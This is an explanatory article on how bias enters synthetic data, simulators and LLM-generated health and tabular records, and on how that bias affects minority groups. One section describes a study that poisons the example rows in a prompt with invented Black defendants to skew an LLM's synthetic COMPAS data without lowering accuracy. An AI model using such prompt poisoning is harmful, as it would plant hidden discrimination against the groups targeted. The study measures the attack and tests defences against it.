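# Bias in Synthetic Data and Simulators: How It Reaches AI Systems and What It Means for Minority Groups

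## Synthetic data, simulators and the two ways they can be unfair

Synthetic data are artificial records, images, text or scenes used in place of real-world data. Two kinds of program produce them. A generator is a model that learns the statistical patterns in real data and produces new examples that follow them. A simulator, such as a virtual road with virtual pedestrians, works from rules or from a model of how people and things behave. Developers use the output to train and test AI systems.

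Bias here means a systematic error or inequality that affects some groups of people more than others. It can already be in the real data, and the generator or simulator can add more. Minority groups, meaning those with a small share of the data in question, are often the most exposed. They need not be small in the population. For example, women are a minority group in the records of a clinic that treats mostly men.

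### Why developers use artificial data

In medicine, the usual reason for using synthetic data is privacy. Hospitals can strip names from their records, but a long enough history of illnesses can still single out one patient, as Ortuño, de la Oliva Roque and colleagues (2026) point out in *High‐Fidelity Synthetic Data Replicates Clinical Prediction Performance in a Million‐Patient Diabetes Cohort*. A synthetic patient has no direct link to a real one. Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2020), some of whom worked at the UK medicines regulator, had the same concern in *Generating high-fidelity synthetic patient data for assessing machine learning healthcare software*.

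*When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (Odunlami, Riedlinger and Gottschalk, 2026) notes that good training data can also be prohibitively expensive, and that people who label images by hand make mistakes because the work is tedious. Simulators can also stage events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for, which *The Synthetic Mirror* (Momha, 2025) counts among their main strengths.

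The last reason is a shortage of real cases, and the aim may be to make models fairer. Racial minorities are underrepresented in clinical trials and health data, and models often do worse for them as a result. *Large language models and synthetic health data* describes extra synthetic cases as a possible remedy but warns that the generator may carry over existing biases.

### Three families

Rule-based simulators need no individual records. Synthea, an open-source program described in *Synthetic data in health care*, generates whole patient histories from public health and census statistics, health reports and clinical guidelines. Engineers build "digital twins", detailed simulators of one particular site or machine, for similar purposes. The developer controls everything in a simulator, which is also a weakness. If the rules describe the typical course of a disease, the simulator applies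 that course even to a group in which the disease progresses differently. Researchers can also use this control to study bias. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) presents a set of equations that produce data with a chosen type of bias, so that a researcher can see how that bias alone affects a model.

Generators fitted to real data learn from a sample of actual people. Older, statistical generators estimate how often each value occurs and which attributes depend on which. Newer ones are neural networks. In a generative adversarial network, for example, one network makes examples and another is trained to tell them from real ones. Both kinds of generator are designed to match the sample. Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) write in *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* that when the training data are biased, "faithful generation reproduces the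 bias".

Large language models are the third family. They can write health records or simulate people. *Synthia* (2025), for example, builds artificial personas from social media data and compares their opinions with those of real people within each demographic group. Because a language model learns from its training text, its portrayal of a group may reflect what others have written about that group as much as any record of its members. The families also overlap, since a simulator can use language models for its simulated people.

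### Training on it and testing on it

A model learns from training data, and test data is used to measure how well it learned. Either dataset can be real or synthetic, which gives four combinations.

| Training data | Test data | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Real | Performance on people like those in the records: the usual baseline |
| Synthetic | Real | Whether synthetic data can replace real data for training |
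| Real | Synthetic | Whether a model that learned from real cases copes with artificial ones; sometimes a substitute for a real test |
| Synthetic | Synthetic | How well the model has learned the generator's version of the world |

A developer can learn the most about synthetic training data by comparing the top two rows. *Synthetic Time Series Generation via Complex Networks* (2026) makes this comparison by training the same types of classifier once on real series and once on synthetic series, then testing both on real series. The difference in score is the performance lost by training on synthetic data instead of real data.

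Training on synthetic data instead of real data can reduce performance only slightly, or even improve it. In *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, a chest X-ray classifier trained only on 565,000 synthetic images had an AUROC of 0.756 on real images from the same collection as the real training data, against 0.772 for a classifier trained on real images. (AUROC is roughly the chance that a model ranks a sick patient above a healthy one; 0.5 is guessing.) The classifier trained on synthetic images did better on three of four outside collections, scoring 0.702 against 0.661 on one of them, and there was no significant difference on the fourth.

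Testing on synthetic data is riskier, especially when the training data came from the same generator. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) found that this combination overestimates real performance, because the model copies the generator's mistakes and is then tested on data that contains the same mistakes. Odunlami and colleagues showed how much synthetic and real scores can differ by training an image classifier on correctly labelled synthetic images and deliberately mislabelled real ones. It made errors on as few as 0.5% of synthetic images and as many as 99.25% of real ones. That setup was contrived, and across 90 ordinarily trained architectures the two error rates rose and fell together, so a synthetic score usually carries some information about real performance.

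*Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) treats real test data as the only reliable check, but testing on real data isn't always practical because each case may require a run on a physical robot or an answer from a human labeller. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) explores using generated test cases to help estimate how often a model errs when real ones are scarce.

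### Copying an unequal world, and copying a group badly

A generator can accurately copy an unequal world, or it can copy one group less accurately than another. People call both "bias", but correcting the first means making the data less unequal than the world it describes, while correcting the second means making the data match the poorly copied group more closely.

Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women in a set of real records have a high income. The table shows four synthetic versions of these records.

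| Data set | Men with high income | Women with high income | Gap | Error in copying women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 30% | 10% | 20 points | – |
| Accurate copy | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 0 points |
| Copy that loses high-earning women | 30% | 4% | 26 points | 6 points |
| Copy that blurs women towards men | 30% | 18% | 12 points | 8 points |
| Deliberately equalised data | 20% | 20% | 0 points | 10 points, on purpose |

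The accurate copy reproduces the records correctly, including the 20-point gap. Whether the problem lies in the world or in the way the records describe it, removing the gap means changing the distribution on purpose. *Representative & Fair Synthetic Data* (Tiwald and Ebert, 2021) describes doing this with a well-known census data set. The generator keeps the relationships between attributes but controls for gender and racial bias, so that algorithms learn from "the worlds that we strive to live in". Tiwald and Ebert both worked for MOSTLY AI, a synthetic data company. The copy that loses high-earning women needs instead to be brought closer to the real data, by raising its 4% back to the real 10%.

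Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*. They observe that earlier work on "fair" generators assumes the real data are biased and aims at a different distribution. They instead take the real data as sound and require the synthetic version to serve every group equally well, a criterion that a perfect copy meets.

The blurred copy shows a smaller gap than the real data, so it would score better than the accurate copy on a quick fairness check. Yet it describes women less accurately than the copy that loses the high earners does, and repairing it would widen the gap. A developer therefore has to decide what the data are for before choosing a repair. A researcher measuring pay inequality needs the 20-point gap intact, but a company training a hiring model may not want it.

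Whether a real difference counts as bias is a question of values. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, use the term historical bias for a mismatch between the world as it is and the values a model ought to carry. In 2018, women were 5% of the chief executives of Fortune 500 companies. That statistic is correct, but it does not determine whether an image search for "CEO" should return 5% women. Baumann makes the related point that calling a difference between groups unfair requires a prior belief about what the groups would look like without unfair treatment.

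### Measuring bias and distance

An invented example makes the standard measures easier to follow. A health service wants to find kidney disease early. It has records on 10,000 patients, 9,500 from group A and 500 from group B, and 20% of each group really have the disease.

Representation bias arises when the data hold too few cases from part of the population that the system will serve. If group B makes up 20% of that population, a dataset of 10,000 records should include 2,000 of its members, and one with only 500 underrepresents it. Suresh and Guttag also apply the term to perfectly drawn samples. If a group makes up 5% of the population, such a sample will contain few of its members, and the model may be less reliable for them.

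Label bias is a systematic error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. Suppose 20% of the people in each of two groups have a disease, but doctors record it in 90% of group A's sick patients and only 60% of group B's. The records then show a rate of 18% in group A and 12% in group B. More data of the same kind will not correct this error. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with two imaginary engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles, and adding more pictures of women reduces the problem. The other adds more records of women to a hiring model that rates women low, but this doesn't help because the human ratings the model learns from are skewed.

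Group fairness criteria compare a statistic of a model's decisions across groups. They do not test whether the model treats similar individuals alike. The simplest such statistic is the demographic parity difference, which is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive the favourable outcome. Suppose a model offers follow-up care to exactly those patients whose records show kidney disease. If it selects 18% of group A and 12% of group B, the demographic parity difference is 6 percentage points, or 0.06.

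Equalised odds is a stricter condition. It requires the true positive rate (the share of sick patients whom the model flags) and the false positive rate (the share of healthy patients whom it flags by mistake) each to be the same in every group. Whether the follow-up model meets this condition depends on which outcome is treated as the truth. It passes when scored against the records, with rates of 100% and 0% in both groups, but fails when scored against the disease itself, because it finds 90% of the sick in group A and 60% in group B.

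The two criteria can also conflict. If the disease really affected 20% of one group and 10% of another, a perfectly accurate model would satisfy equalised odds but still show a demographic parity difference of 0.10, which may be desirable in medicine.

A small difference is also worthless when the generator fails so badly that a model learns nothing from its data, since this leaves no disparity to measure. *Portable Causal Fairness Across Synthetic Data Generator Families* (2026) therefore counts only trials in which the downstream model reached an AUROC above 0.6.

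Fidelity, the closeness of synthetic data to the real data they imitate, needs a measure of its own. A common one is total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

TVD(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

Total variation distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Suppose that in both groups 50% of real patients have no other chronic illness, 30% have one and 20% have two or more. For group B's synthetic patients, the shares are 60%, 28% and 12%. The differences are 0.10, 0.02 and 0.08, and the distance is half their sum, 0.10, which means that a tenth of group B's synthetic patients are in the wrong category. If the shares for group A's synthetic patients are 51%, 30% and 19%, its distance is 0.01. The distance for all patients together is about 0.015, which looks excellent.

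Equal distances would still not guarantee that a classifier works equally well for each group. Andrey and colleagues stress that a generator can treat groups alike while the resulting classifier does not. If replacing real data with synthetic data lowers a model's accuracy from 90% to 88% in group A and from 80% to 78% in group B, both groups lose two points, but the ten-point gap between them already existed with the real data.

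### How 5% of the cases vanish into an average

Accuracy behaves in the same way as distance. With 95% of the test cases in group A and 5% in group B,

overall accuracy = 0.95 × (accuracy in A) + 0.05 × (accuracy in B).

If group B makes up 5% of the people a model is tested on, a model that is right for 96% of group A and 60% of group B is right for 94.2% overall. If its accuracy for group B fell by 20 points, its overall accuracy would fall by only one point.

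The harm comes when a developer uses overall accuracy to choose between models. A rival model that is right for 94% of group A and 90% of group B has an overall accuracy of 93.8%, so it would be rejected for scoring 0.4 points lower. But it would have made only 50 errors among the 500 patients in group B, while the chosen model makes 200. Scoring each group separately reveals this difference, provided the test includes enough members of the small group for its score to be reliable.

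### One risk model from patients to test score

Ortuño and colleagues used health records from Andalusia, in southern Spain, to predict which people with diabetes would develop chronic kidney disease. Their study covers every step from patient to test score, and bias can enter at each one.

Bias can start before any data are recorded. If poverty or poor access to care makes some patients sicker, an accurate copy of their data will reproduce that inequality. Bias can also come from the records themselves. The study began with 1,062,550 people and kept the 908,673 who had correctly coded gender and a diabetes diagnosis in adulthood between 2003 and 2022. The data therefore exclude people with undiagnosed diabetes, which can introduce representation bias. Kidney disease also counts only if someone recorded it, which can introduce label bias.

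The generator, a neural network, was trained on 80% of these patients and produced 800,000 synthetic ones in each run. Cleaning removed about 12% of them, mostly because they had no diabetes diagnosis. If a generator produces incoherent histories more often for one group, this kind of cleaning removes a larger share of that group. The synthetic data scored very well on standard fidelity measures, with typical category frequencies matching the real ones almost exactly. These measures did not reveal that most runs produced too many women, or that the balance between the sexes for some rare diagnoses, including autism, shifted in the opposite direction from that for common ones.

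Next, the team trained a risk model on the synthetic patients alone and tested it on the remaining 20% of real patients. It performed about as well as a model trained on real records. But a single model for everyone may suit the larger groups best, particularly where a disease develops differently in different people.

That is a strong result for synthetic training data, and testing on real patients was the right choice because it exposes the generator's mistakes. However, such a test cannot detect errors that its records share with the source data. If no doctor recorded a patient's kidney disease, that patient counts as healthy in both the training data and the test, so a model that overlooks such patients scores no worse. Finding them would require measuring kidney function in a sample of patients, regardless of what their records show.

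## How accurate copying carries inequality into synthetic data

A generator trained on medical records learns the illnesses doctors recorded, which can differ from the illnesses people had. Label bias in the records therefore passes into the synthetic data even when the copying is perfect. Fidelity measures cannot detect this bias because they compare the synthetic data with the same flawed records.

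### How a perfectly calibrated model can be wrong

In the kidney disease example, 20% of each group is ill, but doctors record 90% of the cases in group A and only 60% in group B, so the recorded rates are 18% and 12%. A generator that copies the records accurately reproduces both rates, and a model trained on its output predicts them.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True illness | 20% | 20% |
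| Illness in the records | 18% | 12% |
| Illness in the synthetic data | 18% | 12% |
| Risk that the model predicts | 18% | 12% |
| Error on synthetic test data | 0 points | 0 points |
| Error against true illness | 2 points too low | 8 points too low |

A risk model is calibrated if its predictions match observed rates, so that 12% of people given a 12% risk have the outcome. This model is perfectly calibrated in both groups on synthetic test data. Scoring each group separately doesn't reveal the bias, and neither does testing on real records, because group B's recorded rate is also 12% there.

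If a health service uses these predictions to offer follow-up to anyone with a risk above 15%, everyone in group A qualifies and nobody in group B does, although the two groups are equally ill. For every 10,000 people in each group, 200 sick people in group A and 800 in group B are not recorded as sick.

A better generator could not fix this, because a group in which 20% are ill and doctors find 60% of cases produces the same records as a group in which 12% are ill and doctors find every case. Telling the two apart requires outside evidence, such as blood tests on a random sample of group B. If the tests show that doctors find 60% of cases, dividing the recorded 12% by 0.60 gives the true rate of 20%. An error in that estimate would make the corrected rate wrong too. For example, an estimate that doctors find 75% of cases would give a rate of 16%, which is still 4 points too low.

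In real records, the chance of a diagnosis also varies within groups. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses, so a model that uses the number of visits can learn to treat few visits as a sign of good health.

### When every value is correct but measures the wrong thing

Inequality can also enter through records that contain no mistakes. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but the health system spends $10,000 a year on one and $6,000 on the other because the second has trouble getting appointments. Both amounts are recorded correctly. If a developer uses cost as a stand-in for illness, the second patient looks healthier.

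Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) documented a real case of this in the risk scores that health systems use to choose patients for extra help managing their care. Keough (2026) recounts in *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* that they found the racial bias by asking what the algorithm was predicting, which was cost, not illness. Arrest records have a similar weakness because they depend on where police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

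A faithful synthetic copy of such records would preserve the link between race and cost, and a model trained on the copy could predict cost very well. The remedy is to predict a more direct measure of illness, such as blood pressure or the number of active chronic conditions, but this is possible only if the synthetic data include those columns. If a hospital releases a synthetic version with costs but no clinical measurements, its users have no alternative to using cost as a proxy for illness.

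### Biased examples in a language model's prompt

A language model can write new table rows without being trained on the data set. The user puts some real rows in the prompt and asks for more like them. This suits organisations with too few records to train a generator, but the rows in the prompt strongly influence the output.

Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, measured how the example rows in a prompt influence the synthetic data that four open models generate. They first varied the share of Black people among the example rows. The share in the synthetic data rose linearly with it, and followed it more closely when the prompt held 80 examples than when it held 20. Next they varied the share of high earners among the women in the examples while keeping the men's share at 50%. The share of high earners among the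 synthetic women rose in proportion, while the share among the synthetic men stayed near 50%.

The team also tested intersectional bias, using Granite-8B. They made high incomes more common among Black women and white men in the examples, and less common among white women and Black men, and the model reproduced the pattern. Comparing women with men, or Black people with white people, can miss this bias completely. If all four groups are the same size, and 60% of people in each favoured group have high incomes but only 30% in each of the others, then the rate is 45% for women, men, Black people and white people.

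The team then tested a deliberate attack. One of their data sets was COMPAS, a collection of US records on criminal defendants and whether they reoffended. They replaced 30% or 60% of the 80 real examples in each prompt with invented Black defendants who had reoffended. The invented defendants' other details were unremarkable, such as three to eight earlier offences and no juvenile felonies. The team trained a classifier on each resulting synthetic data set and tested it on real records.

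Each gap below is the difference between Black defendants and everyone else in the share who reoffend in the synthetic data, or in the share the classifier predicts will reoffend. F1 is an accuracy score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Language model | Invented examples | Gap in synthetic data | Gap in predictions for real people | F1 on real people |
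|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Mistral-7B | 60% | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0% | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 30% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 60% | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Qwen-70B | 0% | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-70B | 30% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-70B | 60% | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

A classifier trained on real records had a gap of 0.13 and an F1 of 0.62. In all three models, both gaps grew with the share of invented examples while F1 hardly changed, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the growing gaps. Qwen-70B produced a gap of 0.51 even from unaltered examples, which suggests that the model already contained a strong association. For the fourth model, Granite-8B, the paper gives two conflicting sets of results on these records.

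Removing race from the classifier's inputs narrowed the gap, but it still widened slightly as the attack grew stronger. The invented defendants had similar ages and criminal histories, and those details can partly stand in for race.

Injected bias can also narrow a gap. In a diabetes data set, the invented examples were people aged 21 to 30 with diabetes, which is less common at that age. With Qwen-70B, the gap between age groups fell from 0.70 to 0.20 in the synthetic data and from 0.37 to 0.19 in the classifier's predictions, so this manipulation would have looked like an improvement in a fairness check.

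An overall fidelity check can miss such changes too. On census records with Qwen-70B, the average error in the relationships among untargeted columns rose only from 0.108 to 0.116 when 60% of examples were fake, but the error in the relationship between the targeted group and income nearly tripled, from 0.081 to 0.233.

All the defences the team tried had drawbacks. A filter for unusual rows removed at least 77% of the invented examples in each data set, but also 44% to 53% of the genuine ones. Another method drops examples until the groups in the prompt have nearly equal outcomes. With Qwen-70B on census records, this cut the gap in predictions from 0.12 to 0.01, but the gap in true positive rates rose from 0.09 to 0.36. Telling the same model to balance the outcomes reduced its COMPAS gap from 0.43 to 0.05, but F1 fell to 0.39. Subah (2024), in *Mitigating and Assessing Bias and Fairness*,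 also found that fairness instructions to GPT-4o often made predictions from COMPAS data less accurate.

Few real prompts will contain 24 fake rows out of 80. The straight-line results matter more for ordinary users because they also apply to a hospital whose 80 available patients happen to be unrepresentative.

### Stereotyped patients

Language models can also produce skewed data when the prompt contains no examples. They rely on associations from their training text and often exaggerate real differences between groups.

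In *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 1,000 short patient descriptions, called vignettes, for each of 18 diagnoses. Sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, is more common in women and in people of African ancestry. GPT-4 made the patient Black in 966 of the 1,000 sarcoidosis vignettes, and a Black woman in 810. For multiple sclerosis, which is also more common in women, 96% of the vignettes that gave a gender described a woman. GPT-4 generally included too few Hispanic and Asian patients, but it included too many for hepatitis B and tuberculosis.

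One likely reason is that a model asked for a single typical patient tends to choose the most common kind. If three-quarters of the people with a disease are women, a woman is the best guess every time, so a thousand patients generated this way would include no men. Raising GPT-4's randomness setting made little difference.

Instructions did not fix the problem either. When Zack and colleagues asked GPT-4 to consider how common each disease is in each group, the results barely changed. When they asked it to avoid bias, it overrepresented women and Black patients for every disease.

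Models also create gaps where hardly any exist. In *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) generated 15,000 heart and circulation cases with each of two models. In *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) produced 140,000 synthetic health records with seven open models. Some of their most skewed results are below. The heart failure and heart attack figures come from Krieger's team, and the rest come from Huang's.

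| Condition | Model | Group | Share of synthetic patients | Share of real patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple sclerosis | Qwen-14B | Women | 97% | 76% |
| High blood pressure | Llama 2 13B | Men | 96% | 52% |
| Heart failure | GPT-4 | Men | 90% | about 50% |
| Heart attack | GPT-4o | Men | 93% | about 61% |

Errors this large would matter if developers trained a diagnostic model on the records. Men are 24% of real multiple sclerosis patients but under 3% of those Qwen-14B generated. If the rest of the training data were accurate, a man's apparent risk of the disease would be about a ninth of his real risk. Choosing a larger model may not help, since the larger models in Huang and colleagues' study wrote more complete records but had stronger demographic biases.

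Newer models have improved only in part. Krieger and colleagues found that GPT-4 wrote too many male patients for 14 of 15 conditions, by 30 percentage points on average. GPT-4o did so for 11 conditions, by 19 points, and wrote too many female patients for the other four. *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models* repeated the test with 36,000 vignettes from o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem before answering. The share of at least one racial group was off by more than 20% in 14 of 18 conditions for o3-mini and 16 of 18 for DeepSeek-R1, most often with too many Black patients.

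*Hearsay* (2026) tested more recent models on a different task, diagnosing patients from medical images they were never given. When GPT-5.4 named a disease from a missing MRI scan, it chose multiple sclerosis for 77% of young women and meningioma, a tumour, for 98% of older women. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly declined to diagnose. The test doesn't measure how GPT-5.4 would write a set of patient records, but it suggests that the model still strongly links disease with age and sex.

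Simulators can shrink or reverse differences between groups as well as exaggerate them. Keough had four inexpensive models fill in a depression questionnaire as people from 120 demographic groups. In US survey data, Black adults average 3.24 and white adults 2.91 on a scale from 0 to 24. The simulated averages were about 7.0 for Black adults and 7.2 for white adults, so both groups appeared far more depressed than they are and the small gap between them reversed. Two of the models shrank the gap, and the other two flattened or reversed it. Yet 97% of the simulated patients with raised scores met a formal diagnostic rule, so a clinician reviewing them one at a time would find little wrong.

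A correct figure for the majority can also hide the absence of minority groups. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, software that estimates ethnicity from names classed 74.4% of 250 patients generated by GPT-3.5 as White British, exactly the census share. It classed none as Indian, Pakistani, Bangladeshi, Chinese, Black African or Black Caribbean. These groups make up about 11% of the population, so the sample should have included nearly 30 such patients. The sample was small and names are an imperfect guide to ethnicity, but chance alone is very unlikely to explain the absence of all six groups.

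### Inequality as a setting in a simulator

A rule-based simulator does not learn from individual records, so its developer has to choose the disease rates. These usually come from published statistics, which often count diagnoses. If the published rate for group B is 12% because doctors miss 40% of its cases, a developer who enters 12% builds that label bias into the simulator.

Leaving out a real difference is also a mistake. Suppose a disease affects 10% of group A and 20% of group B, and group B is a fifth of the population. The overall rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 20% = 12%. A simulator that gives everyone a 12% risk reproduces the overall rate but understates group B's rate by 8 points. A health service that used it for planning would provide too little care for that group.

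A check against population totals cannot reveal this, as a study of Synthea's California data shows. In *Evaluating Synthea*, Wagner and Blacketer generated 1,162,848 synthetic Californians and compared them with official figures. They used the standardised mean difference, which puts differences in different quantities on a common scale, and counted up to 8% as very close and over 30% as poor.

| What they compared | Difference from California data |
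|---|---|
| Share of men and women | 1.9% |
| Share of Black people | 1.4% |
| Share of Asian people | 5.2% |
| Share of white people | 34.1% |
| Share of people of other races | 53.2% |
| Oldest age group | 117.0% |
| Coronary heart disease, average across counties | 3.6% |
| High blood pressure, average across counties | 8.9% |

Synthea's disease rates were close for heart disease and fairly close for high blood pressure, though both were too low. However, the rates were compared by county, not by race. The 1.4% for Black people means only that Synthea produced about the right number of them. Its disease rates for a minority group could be badly wrong without changing a county's average much.

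Simulators have an advantage here because a developer can set the rates of illness and diagnosis separately. For example, the developer can give both groups a 20% chance of kidney disease, but give sick people in group A a 90% chance of being diagnosed and those in group B a 60% chance. The simulator then produces both the true condition and the biased record of it, so a researcher can count how many sick people a model misses. The developer still needs data to choose these numbers. If nobody has measured how often doctors miss the disease in group B, the 60% is a guess.

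### Generators that remove unfair links

Some developers design their generators to leave out a chosen link between a protected attribute, such as race or sex, and an outcome.

DECAF, which van Breugel and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which columns influence which others. In an income data set, sex might influence income both directly and through occupation. DECAF learns to generate each column from the columns that influence it, then removes or weakens chosen arrows when it produces new records. Removing only the direct arrow from sex to income leaves men and women with different incomes if they have different occupations. Making their average incomes equal requires blocking the route through occupation too. The method depends on the graph being right. If sex also affects income through working hours and the graph has no arrow for that,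 the link remains in the synthetic data.

In *FairTabGen*, Nagesh, Shakibhamedan and colleagues (2025) tried DECAF on US hospital records. They trained models to predict whether a patient would stay more than four days, and compared results for Black and white patients.

| Training data | AUROC | Demographic parity difference | Average change in prediction when race is switched |
|---|---|---|---|
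| Real records | 0.851 | 0.065 | 0.042 |
| DECAF | 0.816 | 0.012 | 0.097 |
| FairTabGen | 0.644 | 0.001 | 0.025 |

DECAF cut the demographic parity difference by about four-fifths with a fairly small loss of accuracy. But switching a patient's recorded race now changed the prediction by more than twice as much as before, so the data became fairer by one measure and less fair by the other. FairTabGen, in which GPT-4o writes records from 200 real examples, did best on both fairness measures, but its AUROC was much lower, and a model that is so poor at distinguishing long stays from short ones has less room for its predictions to differ by race.

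TabFairGAN instead adds a penalty to the training of a generative adversarial network whenever favourable outcomes are more common in one group than another. The developer sets the size of the penalty, and a larger penalty produces more equal data.

More recent generators use diffusion, which starts from random noise and gradually turns it into a record. *FairDiffuseVQVAE* (Nagesh, Bagheri and Rahmani, 2026) trains a diffusion generator to produce records for a given group, then requests equal numbers from each group. It measures fairness with a parity ratio, the lowest group's rate of positive predictions divided by the highest group's, so 1 means equal rates. The table compares the method with real training data on fairness, and with TabSyn, a diffusion generator with no fairness goal, on accuracy.

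| Data set | Parity ratio, real data | Parity ratio, FairDiffuseVQVAE | AUROC, TabSyn | AUROC, FairDiffuseVQVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Bank marketing | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| COMPAS | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.61 |

Ratios of 0.53 to 0.89 fall short of the demographic parity that the paper says the method achieves "by construction". Requesting equal numbers of men and women changes only how many of each appear. If 30% of men and 10% of women have high incomes, those rates stay the same in a data set that is half women. The gains must come from something else, perhaps the generator blurring the differences between groups, which would also explain some of the lost accuracy. Results also varied a lot between training runs.

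A simpler method, Fair Class Balancing, did better on the bank data. It resamples and interpolates real records, and it reached a parity ratio of 0.72 with an AUROC of 0.91. Its output is so close to real people's records that it offers little privacy, but a developer who only wants a fairer model may not need a generator.

These accuracy losses can be misleading because each score compares predictions with recorded outcomes, even where the records are wrong. In the kidney disease example, suppose the two groups are the same size and the model's only input is the patient's group. Predicting 18% and 12% gives an AUROC of about 0.56 on the records. Predicting the true 20% for everyone gives 0.50, the same as guessing. The correct model scores lower because its predictions no longer reflect how often doctors miss the disease in each group. But where the groups really do differ, removing the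 difference discards useful information and makes the predictions less accurate.

### Why fair data need not give a fair model

A classifier trained on data with equal outcomes across groups can still produce unequal outcomes for real people. Eitan, Cavaglione and colleagues showed this with TabFairGAN in *Fair Synthetic Data Does not Necessarily Lead to Fair Models*. The synthetic data had a small demographic parity difference, but classifiers trained on them could still have a large one when tested on real data. This held for most settings of the fairness penalty. The exceptions were very high settings, where the generator gave nearly every record the most common outcome, and very low ones, where the synthetic data were not fair.

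Suppose a generator produces data in which 45% of men and 45% of women work long hours, and everyone who works long hours has a high income. The synthetic data have no income gap between men and women. A classifier trained on them learns that long hours mean high income. In the real population, 60% of men and 30% of women work long hours, so the classifier predicts high incomes for those same percentages. The generator removed the inequality from the training data, but the predictions are still unequal because real men and women work different hours.

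A developer therefore has to measure fairness on real people after training. If the gap comes back, changing the model or the way people use its predictions may work better than editing the data again.

### The objection that this world does not exist

Critics can fairly say that edited data describe a world that does not exist. In FairTabGen's hospital data, for example, Black patients are 18% of the real records and 49% of the synthetic ones. A hospital that used the synthetic records to plan staffing or estimate demand would be preparing for a different population. In medicine, removing the link between a demographic trait and a disease can also be dangerous. About three-quarters of people with multiple sclerosis are women, and a diagnostic model trained on synthetic data that made the disease equally common in both sexes would underestimate women's risk.

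Developers of these generators reply that the change is intentional. Nagesh and colleagues argue that a model trained on their data should score lower on real records because it can no longer exploit the bias in them. That is a good argument when the difference comes from unfair decisions, such as past loan officers rejecting qualified applicants. It is much weaker for hospital stays or disease rates, where a gap may reflect missed diagnoses, poor access to care, biology or all three. Removing the whole gap treats these causes alike, although they need different remedies. Better data on missed diagnoses would correct the records, while poor access to care is a real problem that a health service should be able to see.

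The same paper warns that a model trained on edited data "may appear fair while operating in a biased world". The risk grows when the data are passed on. A researcher who used them to study racial differences in hospital stays would find almost none, and could not tell from the data that a developer had removed those differences. Anyone who releases such data should state which links they removed and why, and keep an unedited version for people who need to measure the inequality.

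## Why generators depict small groups less accurately

Synthetic data can describe one group well and another badly, even when the developer starts from sound records and doesn't intend to change them. The small group is usually described less accurately. Andrey and colleagues investigated why, using generators simple enough that a researcher can know in advance which patterns each one can learn.

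### What counts as disparate impact

Their definition compares what each group loses when synthetic data replace real data. Let f be a use of the data, such as training a classifier, and let u measure how well the result works for a group, for example its accuracy on real members of that group. The loss for group k is

Lₖ = u(f(real data), real test cases from k) − u(f(synthetic data), real test cases from k)

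and the generator has no disparate impact if, for every pair of groups k and s,

|Lₖ − Lₛ| ≤ τ

where τ is the largest difference the developer will accept.

In one of the team's experiments, training on synthetic data lowered a classifier's AUROC by 0.77 points for white men and 1.37 points for Black men, on a scale where 100 is perfect. The losses differ by 0.60 points, so the generator passes if τ is one point and fails if τ is half a point. The paper leaves the choice of τ to the developer, who should consider how much harm a worse model could do.

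The result also depends on how the data are used. If f leaves the data unchanged and u is the distance between real and synthetic records within a group, the definition requires equal fidelity across groups instead.

### Too simple a form, too few records

Approximation error arises when the form of the generator is too simple for a group's data. The generators in this study link the columns of a table in a graph and let each column depend directly on only a few others. Suppose each column can depend on only one other. In group A, illness depends on age alone, so the generator can copy the pattern. In group B, 40% of older smokers are ill but only 10% of older non-smokers. If half of group B's older people smoke, a generator that links illness only to age gives every older person in the group a 25% risk. This is 15 points too low for the smokers and 15 points too high for the non-smokers,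 and adding more records would not reduce the error.

Estimation error comes from having too few records, so adding more reduces this kind of error. If 30% of a group has an illness, the rate in a random sample of 2,000 members will typically be off by about 1 percentage point, compared with about 10 points in a sample of 20.

To separate the two errors, Andrey and colleagues created artificial populations described by six yes/no variables, including group membership, and drew 40,000 records from each. They put Group 1 at a disadvantage.

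| Setting | Group 1's share of records | Most columns that one column depends on, group 1 | The same, group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Fewer samples | 10% | 2 | 2 |
| Higher complexity | 50% | 3 | 2 |
| Double disadvantage | 10% | 3 | 2 |

The experiment used ten random sets of probabilities for each setting and compared the two groups' total variation distances from the real data. When group 1 had a tenth of the records, every method copied it less accurately than group 2, even though a tenth was still 4,000 records. One method kept the difference between the groups below 0.01 throughout, but it always copied the minority less accurately.

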